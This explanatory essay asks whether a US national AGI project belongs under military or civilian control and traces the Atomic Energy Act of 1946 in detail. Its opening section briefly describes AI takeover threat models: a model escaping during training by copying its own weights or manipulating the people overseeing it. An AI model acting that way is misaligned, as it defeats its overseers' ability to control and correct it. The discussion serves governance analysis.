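# Civilian or military control of a national AGI project, and the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

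## What civilian control means and what a national AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. A government that decides to build AGI itself must choose which part of the government will do the work. In the United States, the choice is mainly between the Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and a civilian agency outside it.

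The United States faced a similar choice in 1945. The Army had built the atomic bomb, and Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. After nearly a year of drafts and negotiation, President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. On January 1, 1947, a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Army's entire atomic program, including weapons work. People debating AGI now often cite this precedent, but it is easy to misread, partly because "civilian control" has two meanings and partly because "control" covers several powers that different bodies can hold.

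### What would make an AGI project national

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would still need computers to run it, but would avoid the cost and time of training. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined foreign states from stealing their weights without government help. Some people give this as one reason for bringing AGI development under government control.

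Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as its builders intend. Researchers have not solved it for systems more capable than people and disagree widely about how hard it will be. The worst result of failing is loss of control, which Barnett and Scher (2025) define in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that do not match humanity's interests. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman systems soon.

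The danger can also arise before the system is finished. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a capable enough model might escape during training, by copying its own weights off the developer's machines or by manipulating the people overseeing it. If that is right, a government cannot treat the choice of developer as merely administrative, because the developer would face the danger before anyone uses the finished system.

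A project is national when a government owns it, directs it, or controls it through binding contracts. Barnett and Scher list the likely routes as nationalizing AI companies, starting a government project, or forming a partnership with private developers. Control through contracts may require the least new legislation. Under the Defense Production Act, the executive branch can compel companies to accept contracts it judges necessary for national defense, and the President can control how scarce materials and services reach the market. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use these powers to monopolize the computing hardware needed for large training runs, which would shut down rival projects without nationalizing any companies. It is contested whether the government could do this in practice without the support of Congress or the courts.

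Barnett and Scher expect the government to begin with export controls on chips, money for data centers and help with security at AI companies. These measures fall short of a national project because they influence what companies build but leave the decision to the companies.

A national project can leave most of the work in private hands, as the atomic program did. In a statement of July 24, 1948, Truman described a program under a federal agency in which industrial firms and research organizations ran the plants and laboratories under contract (Truman Library 1948). The same engineers might therefore do the work under military or civilian control, and the choice between the two is mostly about who signs the contracts, sets the terms and can stop the work.

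### Two meanings of civilian control

Civilian control, in its older sense, means that elected and appointed civilians command the armed forces. The President is commander in chief, and a civilian secretary heads their department. In the other sense, it means that an agency outside the armed forces and their department does the work. An Army laboratory is under civilian control only in the older sense.

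Every proposal of 1945 left civilians in command of the military, and even the Army's leaders did not ask to keep control of atomic energy. On October 9, 1945, Secretary of War Robert Patterson, himself a civilian, urged a House committee to speed a bill for a nine-man commission. According to a press caption in the Truman Library (1945) collection, Patterson said that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that the War Department wanted to be relieved of it. On November 28, Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that control should go to "a special commission independent of any existing Government agency." Groves wanted that commission to have complete authority over the field, subject only to Congress and the President.

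The dispute was over how large a role the military would have inside the new agency. Critics of the War Department's bill held that it gave the military too much power over the future of the technology, and Truman came to agree. In a letter to Senator Brien McMahon dated February 1, 1946 (Truman Library, 1946), he asked for a commission "composed exclusively of civilians," adding that this should not bar former officers. Groves opposed McMahon's rival bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the low military presence among his objections, along with weak security and a rule that commissioners serve full time.

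Truman later conflated the two meanings. In his 1948 statement, he gave as the first principle of the Act that "a free society places the civil authority above the military power," and concluded that atomic energy belongs in civilian hands. This does not follow, because a President who commands the Army already places civil authority above military power, and would still do so if he left the bomb with the Army. The case for a separate agency needs a further reason, such as a belief that a department whose job is to fight wars will neglect safety, keep too much secret, or give too little support to non-military uses.

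The term "civilian control" can cause the same confusion in the argument about AGI. A supporter of a Defense Department project can truthfully say that it would be under civilian control, because the Secretary of Defense and the President are civilians. An opponent who demands civilian control wants a developer other than the Defense Department. A civilian developer may still make weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, and in a 1948 statement Truman cited the improvement in those weapons as a vindication of civilian control.

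### Six powers that make up control

Even when the two meanings are kept separate, "who controls it?" rarely has a single answer, so it helps to divide control into six powers and ask who holds each one.

| Power | For an atomic weapon | For an AGI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Legal title to the fissionable material, the plants and the weapons | Legal title to the model weights and the computers that train and run the model |
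| Custody | Physical possession of the weapon | Possession of the model weights |
| Authority to use | The right to order a detonation | The right to decide what the system does, and for whom |
| Approval of safety | The right to refuse a design, plant or test as unsafe | The right to hold up training or release until the evidence of safety is good enough |
| Access to information | The right to see designs, stockpile figures and accident reports | The right to see test results, capabilities and records of incidents |
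| Power to overrule | The right to reverse another body's decision on any of these | The same |

Money is missing from the list because Congress votes it whether the developer is military or civilian.

The proposals of 1945 tended to group these powers together. Truman's message to Congress of October 3, 1945 (Truman Library, 1945) would have given the commission every government-owned uranium deposit, stockpile and plant, and the power to write the security rules for information. In practice the powers were soon separated, most clearly for the weapons themselves. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on The President and the Bomb by the historian Alex Wellerstein and a colleague, describes how this happened. The Act let the President direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but Truman feared that the military might use them prematurely, and under him the Commission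 kept almost the entire stockpile. From Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward, a civilian agency developed the weapons and the military had custody of nearly all of them, but the military could not use one without authority from the President, given directly or delegated in advance.

The Act doesn't specify who may order a nuclear strike, although writers often cite it as the legal basis for the President's sole authority. The provision they rely on concerns manufacture and delivery. A law can therefore settle custody in detail and leave authority over use to custom and the President's powers as commander in chief. An AGI statute could easily repeat this omission by specifying which agency stores the weights but not who may use the model. The omission would matter because a department that was only supposed to store the weights could run the model if it had enough computers.

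### The Manhattan District in August 1945

In August 1945 the Manhattan Engineer District, a unit of the Army Corps of Engineers, held most of these powers over American atomic energy. The Corps names its districts after places, and this one had its first headquarters in Manhattan.

Civilian scientists in the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran the early research before the Army took over. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's own account from 1945, records Bush's advice in late 1941 that the Army should take charge once full-scale construction began. The planners chose the Army because the Corps of Engineers knew how to build huge plants quickly and because, as FAS's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains, the program's leaders thought the Army was the organization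 best prepared to enforce secrecy in wartime. Neither reason has much to do with the Army's skill at using weapons, and its construction experience mattered less once the plants were built.

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 contractor employees at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Turnover was so high, about 20 percent a month among construction workers at Hanford in Washington State, that the project made roughly 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the bombing of Hiroshima. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, accounted for a couple of thousand of them at most. In his statement announcing the bombing on August 6, 1945, reproduced in a TCC library guide, Truman said that more than 65,000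 people were still operating the plants.

Truman put the cost at two billion dollars, which was a little high for that date. Monthly figures from the Commission's official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, add up to about $1.75 billion through August 1945 and do not pass $2 billion until May 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. Most of what Congress had to place under civilian or military control was heavy industry. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the District separated uranium, took 63 percent of the spending, Hanford, which made plutonium, took 21 percent, and Los Alamos took 4 percent.

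Wartime law had made this possible. U.S. Congress' *First War Powers Act, 1941* (1941), which became law eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, let the President move functions between agencies, but only for matters relating to the conduct of the war. It also let war agencies sign contracts and pay in advance without following ordinary government contracting law. The bomb project relied on this exemption. According to a Department of Energy memorandum (1985), the prime contracts carried a clause setting aside other provisions of law under the War Powers Act, and the government indemnified the chemical company DuPont and the University of Chicago against any liability arising from the work.

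Both powers were to expire six months after the end of the war, or sooner if Congress or the President chose. They outlasted Japan's surrender because the legal termination of a war is a separate act that can come much later. In a February 1947 message, Truman was still telling departments to stop using powers that dated from the emergencies of 1939 and 1941 (Truman Library, 1947). The Army was therefore able to carry on until the Commission replaced it, but it was running a permanent industry on temporary authority. Truman told Congress in October 1945 that the war powers had been adequate to create the enterprise "as a war project" and that peace called for new legislation. He also wanted a ban on producing, using, importing or exporting the materials of atomic energy except on the commission's terms. The 1941 Act had no such ban, and without one the government would own the existing plants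 but have no lasting control over anyone who set out to build another.

Groves told the senators in November that the project was losing key staff daily and could not make them acceptable offers until there was a national policy. The Department of Energy's *Postscript*, an official history, describes what followed. Groves at first tried only to hold the complex together for its next owner, but in early 1946 he accepted that the wait would be long and began to plan further ahead. The operating contracts were running out, and General Electric took over Hanford after DuPont insisted on leaving. The graphite cores of Hanford's three reactors were swelling, so in March 1946 the Army put one on standby and cut the power of the other two to save them. So many experienced people had left Los Alamos that the Army concluded the laboratory could not, at least for the moment, keep its plutonium bombs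 ready for war.

This is weak evidence against the Army as a manager, because Groves was only running the project until Congress created a successor, and any agency in that position would have struggled to keep its scientists. But it explains why everyone involved, including Groves, pressed Congress to pass a law quickly.

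## The War Department's bill and the campaign against it, 1945

Work on a peacetime law began in July 1944, a year before the first bomb test, when Vannevar Bush, his colleague Irvin Stewart and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote a proposal for controlling atomic energy within the United States. In September Conant sent it to Henry Stimson, Patterson's predecessor as Secretary of War. In May 1945 Stimson set up the secret Interim Committee to advise Truman on using the bomb and on postwar policy. Its eight members, who included Bush and Conant, were all civilians.

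In June the committee asked George Harrison, a member and insurance executive working for Stimson, to prepare legislation. Harrison gave the job to two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. They started from the 1944 proposal and modeled the new agency on the Manhattan Project. The committee reviewed their draft on July 19, three days after the first test explosion in New Mexico.

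Because the project was still secret, hardly anyone outside it could comment on the draft. After Hiroshima the lawyers could consult the Attorney General and the Army's chief legal officer, and the draft went to Truman in August. Accounts differ on how thoroughly the rest of the government reviewed it. Atomic Archive reports that the affected agencies approved the bill, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that it reached Congress without clearance from the Bureau of the Budget or any other department. The State Department had certainly seen the bill, because it objected that it was still trying to work out an international agreement on atomic energy.

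On October 3, 1945, the day of Truman's message to Congress, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the May-Johnson bill. May chaired the House Military Affairs Committee and had the bill sent there at once. The Senate that day ordered Johnson's copy, S. 1463, to lie on the table, so no committee had it (Congressional Record, 1945).

### What the bill would have set up

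The bill placed atomic energy under a commission of nine part-time members. In Royall and Marbury's first draft, five were civilians and four were officers. The military seats seem to have become optional by October, since *Scientists and public issues* (1982), a retrospective in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a part-time commission that "could include military representatives." The lawyers wanted experts to run the field with as little political interference as possible, so they gave the commissioners indefinite terms and limited the President's power to remove them.

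A full-time administrator and deputy administrator would run the agency from day to day. The bill expressly allowed members of the armed forces to hold these posts. According to the National WWII Museum, civilians would normally fill both, but the President could appoint officers if he declared a threat to security. The bill also stressed that the administrator must keep the deputy fully informed, which critics took as a sign that the War Department was planning on an Army officer as administrator and a Navy officer as deputy. Only people with technical qualifications could sit on the four advisory boards, which would cover military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine.

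The bill would have given the commission very broad powers to acquire property, run plants, do its own research and regulate everyone else's. It would have had sole custody of raw materials, production plants, technical information and patents connected with fissionable material. It would also have written its own security rules and set its own arrangements for administration and audit. Atomic Archive gives the penalty for breaking the security rules as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum gives the same fine but a maximum of five years.

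This design resembled the wartime arrangement, in which a small committee supervised Groves while he ran the project. The drafters had seen that arrangement produce a bomb in about three years. They had less reason to ask how it would work in peacetime, when the agency might last for decades and would no longer have a single urgent goal.

### The supporters' reasons

May called his first witnesses on October 9. Groves, Bush and Conant told the House committee that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Bush added that in a "nationalistic world" every country would try to catch up, so the United States had to be strong and needed a suitable law at home. Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, testified that "the war is not over, only the military phase of it."

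According to Atomic Archive, Groves preferred part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would agree to serve if they could keep their other work. This is plausible, but a board of people with other jobs would also have relied heavily on its full-time administrator.

Speed also mattered a great deal, because the project was already losing staff. An imperfect law passed in October could look better than a good one passed the following summer.

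Three of the project's best-known physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and the former Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Fermi's support is surprising, because the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes him as saying that the United States would lose its scientific lead "unless research is free and outside of control." The bill's opponents said much the same thing. The project's senior physicists and those in its laboratories seem to have disagreed less about what good research needed than about how far to trust the commission to provide it.

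### The opponents' reasons

Opposition was strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and at Oak Ridge. Some of the Chicago scientists had already questioned the use of the bomb against Japan during the war, in the Franck Report and in a petition organized by the physicist Leo Szilard. In October the scientists first objected to the procedure, because May had planned only one day of hearings and the witnesses were close to the War Department. Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion."

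May gave way and held a second day of hearings on October 18. The printed record, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session* (1945), covers only those two days, in 141 pages. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, testified that the bill was too stringent and would keep young scientists out of the field. A physicist could hardly discuss an experiment freely if the commission decided afterward which facts were secret and the penalty was years in prison. The scientists had put up with such rules during the war but saw no reason to accept them in peacetime, when they expected to resume exchanging results with colleagues, including those abroad.

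Edward Levi, a law professor whom the Chicago scientists recruited, objected to the bill's treatment of research in general. He said the government could not support a bill that amounted to a judgment about how research is best carried out. Truman's message had asked the commission to "interfere as little as possible with private research and private enterprise." The bill had similar language about the general welfare and the advancement of science, but a group of scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories pointed out that the bill provided no way to enforce that language.

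Szilard also gave the House committee a petition in which the Chicago and Oak Ridge groups argued that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President or anyone else for policy. They added that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review," because their security rules could keep the facts from potential critics.

Two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, opposed the bill from the inside. Newman later worked for the Senate committee that replaced it with another bill, and Miller wrote the legislative history in *A Law Is Passed* (1948).

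Many scientists also saw the domestic law as a signal to other countries. They wanted international control of atomic energy, and Urey favored a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. They thought that if the United States put its military in charge of atomic energy, other governments would conclude that the country saw it mainly as a weapon. Time magazine reported that the scientists believed the bill's emphasis on secrecy reflected the same view.

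### How much military control the bill allowed

The public campaign reduced these objections to a slogan, military versus civilian control, and Senator McMahon later framed the dispute the same way. The slogan was only partly fair to the bill. The bill would have taken atomic energy away from the War Department, which, Patterson told the House committee, wanted to be rid of it. The President could have appointed civilians to the commission and to both full-time posts. The bill was also not meant to settle who could order the use of a bomb. Truman told reporters that the domestic part of his message concerned peacetime purposes and that control for wartime use would be "taken up at a later date" (*President's News Conference*, Truman Library).

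But another President could have made a serving general the administrator and an admiral his deputy, and put more officers on the commission. The part-time commissioners would then have depended on those two officers for most of what they knew. The commission would still have owned the plants and materials, but officers would have had day-to-day control over custody, access to information and any decision to stop unsafe work, so the Army's wartime management could in effect have continued.

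The slogan also left out the problem of removal. A President can relieve a general of command at any time, but under this bill he could not have dismissed a commissioner so easily. The bill would therefore have weakened civilian control in the older sense, because the President would have had less power over atomic energy than he had while the Army managed it in 1945. This objection would have applied just as strongly to a commission of nine civilians, so replacing the officers would not have met it.

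### How the bill lost

Szilard and others went to Washington to meet members of Congress, and scientists at the project's sites formed associations. In November 1945 these associations created the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) by January 1946. It had a small office in Washington and one secretary. According to FAS's *Our History*, its aims were the international control and peaceful use of atomic energy, and the freedom of scientists and their research. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists were angry enough to talk of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

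The scientists had an unusual advantage because few members of Congress understood the subject and the public was curious about the people who had built the bomb. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labor unions, joined the campaign for civilian control. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, said that the bill affected relations with every nation and that the public must know more before Congress acted.

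This pressure led to a second House hearing and some changes to the bill, but did not stop it in committee. May's Military Affairs Committee rewrote it as H.R. 4566 and sent it to the full House with a report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945), that included minority views. The full House never voted on the bill, although the National WWII Museum says that it "sailed through the House."

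In the Senate the bill ran into a contest, begun a month earlier, over which committee should handle atomic energy. According to *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a short report in New Zealand's Evening Post, Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan proposed in early September that a joint committee of six senators and six representatives study the bomb, while McMahon introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. Neither senator wanted the Military Affairs Committee to settle the matter quickly. Vandenberg used a parliamentary maneuver to hold up Johnson's bill. He did not object to a military role as such, since he later sponsored the amendment that gave the armed forces a formal voice in the new agency.

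Vandenberg's joint committee was never created, but on October 22, four days after the second House hearing, the Senate agreed to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Record lists McMahon first among the committee's members, and he became chairman. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the resolution gave the eleven members a mandate for a "full, complete, and continuing study" of the development, use and control of atomic energy.

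The membership of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy did not especially favor the scientists. It included Johnson himself, Vandenberg, and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral. McMahon's choice of staff helped the scientists more. The record of the December 6 hearing, at which the Los Alamos physicist Philip Morrison testified, lists Condon as scientific adviser and Newman as special assistant. Two opponents of the War Department's bill were therefore advising the senators who would write its replacement. The committee had begun its hearings on November 27, and it spent most of the rest of the year learning the physics and its possible uses.

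Meanwhile, John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, the White House agency managing the return to a peacetime economy, gave Truman an analysis of the bill's faults. He wrote that it neglected research into peaceful uses and that a good law should rest on scientific advice. Truman withdrew his support. The War Department's side did not give up immediately, and the Interim Committee, which had formally disbanded in November, met once more in December to discuss amendments. But McMahon introduced a rival bill on December 20, and in a letter the following February Truman asked for an all-civilian commission.

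The scientists supplied the arguments and much of the public pressure behind this result. They usually get the credit for it, and FAS describes itself as instrumental in it. But on their own they failed to stop the bill in May's committee, and it might well have become law if the Senate had acted as fast as the War Department hoped. Vandenberg's delay and McMahon's new committee gave the opposition the time it needed to persuade Truman.

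### How far safety figured

Safety, in the sense of preventing accidents and protecting workers and neighbors from radiation, played little part in either side's main arguments. Truman came closest in his message, when he referred to "the hazards of misuse" and to atomic force "in ignorant or evil hands." He mostly meant people who might obtain the materials or knowledge without permission, and he proposed government ownership, licensing and security rules as the remedy. Groves, Bush and Conant also defended the commission's powers as a way to prevent misuse.

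The opponents feared an arms race ending in atomic war, and thought that military influence and secrecy would make it more likely. Their main complaints were not that the Army had run the plants carelessly or that a civilian agency would have fewer accidents. The working scientists cared most about freedom of research and the penalties for talking about it, and the fear of military power gave them a cause the public could share.

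The senators cared most about secrecy. Time's *The Congress* reported in 1946, after five months of argument in the special committee, that the members all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists told them there was no secret to keep. The senators disagreed about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The fight of 1945 is therefore poor evidence that Americans chose a civilian agency because they expected it to be safer.

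One of the scientists' arguments applies to safety, although they made it about policy in general. They warned in their petition that the commission could use its security rules to withhold facts that critics would need. An agency with that power could also withhold an accident report, whether its administrator was a general or a civilian.

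## How the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided authority

McMahon's bill, S. 1717, proposed five full-time commissioners instead of the War Department's nine part-time ones and had no clause letting serving officers hold the top posts. According to the National WWII Museum, the bill also put the commission in charge of producing fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and of making and storing nuclear weapons. Over seven months, Congress kept the all-civilian commission but gave the armed forces a formal right to be consulted, and it turned a bill that had favored openness into an unusually strict secrecy law.

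### From McMahon's bill to the President's signature

McMahon's original bill offered scientists nearly all the openness about information they could have asked for. Its stated purposes included the "free dissemination of basic scientific information," with "maximum liberality" in releasing related technical information, as quoted in *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

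Hearings on the bill began in January 1946, and McMahon asked for the President's views. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), Truman said he wanted the commissioners to be full-time civilians, though he would have preferred only three because larger boards had proved unwieldy. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, because he thought the drawbacks of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own a substance that affected the whole country's safety. But he did not want the monopoly to cover every device that used atomic energy, so he proposed compulsory licensing of private patents on such devices, at regulated fees. He also asked for guarantees that controls on information would not stifle science.

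Groves's complaints about weak security and the small military presence applied to the whole scheme. Atomic Archive also records his narrower objection that the bill left atomic weapons in civilian custody. An officer who might have to fight at short notice had an obvious reason to object to relying on another agency for his bombs.

On February 16 the news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and that 22 people were under arrest. McMahon called a closed session with J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), Secretary of State James Byrnes, and Groves. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. This helped the advocates of tighter control, although it was weak evidence that soldiers guard secrets better than civilians. The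 leak dated from the period of Army control, though Nunn May had worked in the project's Canadian branch, where Groves had less authority.

When the case arose, Congress already doubted whether the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic secrets, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. The bill's distinction between basic science and related technical information was also proving hard to draw. The senators dropped the distinction and changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information."

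Vandenberg's amendment gave the armed forces their place in the new system. The first version, in March 1946, would have let a military board review any matter it considered relevant to the common defense and security. Supporters of civilian control protested loudly, and with good reason. The final Act makes the common defense and security the "paramount objective" of the whole atomic program, so a right to review everything related to that objective would have had no obvious limit. Vandenberg and his colleagues limited the board's review to military applications, and the revised amendment created the Military Liaison Committee.

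The Senate passed the bill on June 1 by voice vote, without opposition. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who had opposed the War Department's bill the previous autumn, sponsored it in the House. She argued that the American lead in weapons would be temporary whatever Congress did, but that a good law could preserve the country's lead in science. The House passed its version on July 20 by 265 votes to 79.

Time reported that the House had put one military representative on the commission, so the 265-member majority was not voting for an all-civilian commission. In the conference that reconciled the House and Senate versions, the senators, led by Vandenberg, rejected the military seat, and the House gave way. The conference also removed most of the other substantive amendments. Both houses agreed to the result on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

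| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill as introduced, December 1945 | Act as passed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, with indefinite terms | Five, full-time | Five, full-time, with staggered five-year terms after an initial two years |
| Posts for serving officers | Could include administrator, deputy administrator and seats on the commission | No exemption allowing officers to serve | One post, Director of the Division of Military Application, which an officer must hold |
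| Formal military voice | Advisory board on military applications, besides any officers in the posts above | No liaison committee | Military Liaison Committee, with a route of appeal to the President |
| Materials and weapons | Commission has sole custody of raw materials and production plants | Commission controls production of fissionable material and the making and storage of weapons | Commission owns fissionable material, plants and weapons, but the President may order weapons delivered to the armed forces |
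| Information | Commission writes its own security rules, with prison terms of up to five or ten years (accounts differ) | Basic science free, related technical information released liberally | Restricted Data secret by law, with penalties up to death |

### The commissioners and their manager

U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) does not require the five commissioners to be civilians. Truman's letter suggests that older laws made such a clause unnecessary. He wrote that an all-civilian commission followed principles "embodied in our statutes since 1870." Those laws restricted officers from holding civil posts and drawing a second salary, and section 2(d) of the Act waived them for only one job, director of the Division of Military Application. Former officers could still serve on the commission. Truman's first five appointees included Lewis Strauss, who had reached the rank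 of rear admiral in the Navy, as well as the physicist Robert Bacher and David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company.

The President appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose the chairman. He had to describe each nominee's experience and qualifications to the Senate. No commissioner could have any other job. The terms of the first five all ended two years after the Act became law, which gave the President and the Senate an early chance to replace the whole commission. After that, one seat would come open each year.

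The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The law governing the Federal Trade Commission used the same words, and in 1935 the Supreme Court had held that they prevented a President from dismissing a commissioner over a policy disagreement. The Act therefore kept some of the independence from the President that critics had objected to in the War Department's bill. A President who disliked the Commission's approach to weapons or safety might have to wait years for enough vacancies to change it.

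The President had more influence over the General Manager than over the commissioners. The manager ran the agency's daily business, in place of the administrator that the War Department had wanted. The President appointed the manager with the Senate's consent, and the Act set no grounds for removal. The commissioners could only recommend an appointment or dismissal to the President. But the manager could exercise only the functions that the commissioners assigned.

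### The armed forces' place

Congress required a member of the armed forces to head only one of the Commission's four divisions, the Division of Military Application. The commissioners appointed its director, who could use only the powers they delegated to the division. An officer would therefore manage the weapons work inside the agency, but under civilians who could replace him with another officer. Unlike the two full-time posts in the War Department's bill, this post carried no authority over the rest of the program.

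The Military Liaison Committee was outside the Commission, and the Secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members and set their number. Although Vandenberg had narrowed the committee's scope, the Commission still had to consult it on all matters that the committee itself considered related to military applications. These matters included the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, the supply of fissionable material for military research, and control of information about weapons. The Commission had to keep the committee fully informed about such matters before it, and the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed about all the atomic energy activities of the two departments.

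Section 2(c) set out how the armed forces could contest a decision. If the committee concluded that something the Commission had done, planned to do or failed to do was adverse to the departments' responsibilities, it could refer the matter to the two Secretaries. Either Secretary could then take it to the President, whose decision was final. An appeal needed a civilian Secretary's support, so officers could not reach the President through this route on their own. The Act did not require the Commission to stop work while an appeal was pending.

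No one else had a comparable right of appeal. The General Advisory Committee, whose nine members the President appointed "from civilian life," advised on scientific and technical questions about materials, production and research. It had to meet at least four times a year and chose its own chairman. It could tell the commissioners that a program was technically unsound, but it had no statutory way to appeal their decision. Scientific advisers who disagreed with the commissioners therefore had less legal recourse than the Army or Navy, even though civilians controlled the agency.

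### Who owned the materials, plants and weapons

Three sections established the monopoly. Section 4 made the Commission the exclusive owner of every plant that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Section 5 gave it title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any that a private researcher might lawfully produce later. The Commission would pay the researcher compensation and could let them keep possession of the material. Section 9 directed the President to transfer to the Commission everything the government held in this field, including weapons and their parts, drawings, patents and contracts.

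Uranium ore stayed in private hands because the rules for "source materials" were looser, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer more than unimportant quantities without a license. Congress also extended the government's monopoly to inventions. It revoked, with compensation, existing patents on anything useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and banned new ones.

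These provisions gave the government the lasting control over would-be competitors that the Army had lacked under wartime law. The Commission owned its plants but could hire companies to run them, as long as they did not subcontract without permission. It could also continue the Manhattan District's contracts.

The monopoly also bound the rest of the government. Section 6 made it unlawful for any "person" to make or acquire an atomic weapon except as the Commission authorized, and section 18 defined a person to include the United States and its agencies. The Act therefore did more than change the management of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. It also barred the Army from setting up a rival program on its own initiative.

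### The President's powers over weapons

The President could lift that bar. Under section 6 he could direct the Commission to authorize the armed forces to manufacture weapons, or to deliver finished weapons or fissionable material to them for whatever use he considered necessary for national defense. He needed neither a new law nor the commissioners' consent. Congress had therefore made civilian custody of weapons the default but let the President change it. Truman mostly kept the weapons in civilian custody, while Eisenhower transferred many of them to the armed forces.

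The Commission could research military uses and make bombs only to the extent that the President had given his "express consent and direction," which he had to renew at least once a year. He also had to decide each year how much fissionable material the Commission would produce. Neither the commissioners nor the generals could enlarge the arsenal on their own authority, and if a President did nothing, bomb production would lose its legal basis within a year.

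The entry on the Act in The President and the Bomb describes the President as the authorized mediator between the civilian and military authorities. That description fits section 2(c), under which he settled disputes between them on appeal, but it understates his role under section 6, under which he gave the orders. The Commission was most independent in matters the President was unlikely to follow closely, such as how it ran its plants.

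### Restricted Data

Section 10 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Information left the category only when the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security.

Quist explains that anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified," whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official examines and classifies it. The government's only choice about Restricted Data is whether to release it. The reasoning for automatic secrecy was that a new discovery might be so important that it needed protection before any official had seen it.

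Anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Disclosing it to give a foreign nation an advantage carried up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. The maximum was ten years and $10,000 for someone who had neither intent but had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Prosecutors could bring a case only at the express direction of the Attorney General, who first had to advise the Commission.

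A conviction under these provisions required intent or reason to believe that harm or foreign advantage would follow, so not every careless remark was a crime. Security clearance was a more routine control on scientists in the program. Contractors and licensees had to promise in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved access. People the Manhattan District had already cleared could keep working in the meantime.

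It is less clear whether Restricted Data included the work of a scientist working alone, without government money or documents. The definition had no exception for private work. A law review article reprinted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled. It concluded that the law was too ambiguous to support a wider reading. But it also found that, to the extent legislators considered private discoveries at all, they had scientists' work in mind.

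According to the same article, the definition could cover evidence that a reactor was unsafe, a discovery that would make nuclear power safer, or a study finding more cancer among workers in the weapons program. The article covers the successor law of 1954, but the breadth of the definition dates from 1946. The Commission could release such material, but the decision was its own even when the criticism might embarrass it. Section 10 directed it to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs.

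*Where It All Began*, an Energy Department pamphlet, describes the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over Restricted Data as unilateral. The armed forces had to make their case through the Military Liaison Committee, which could appeal if it thought the Commission was releasing too much about weapons. The Act provided no equivalent appeal for scientists or members of the public who thought the Commission was releasing too little.

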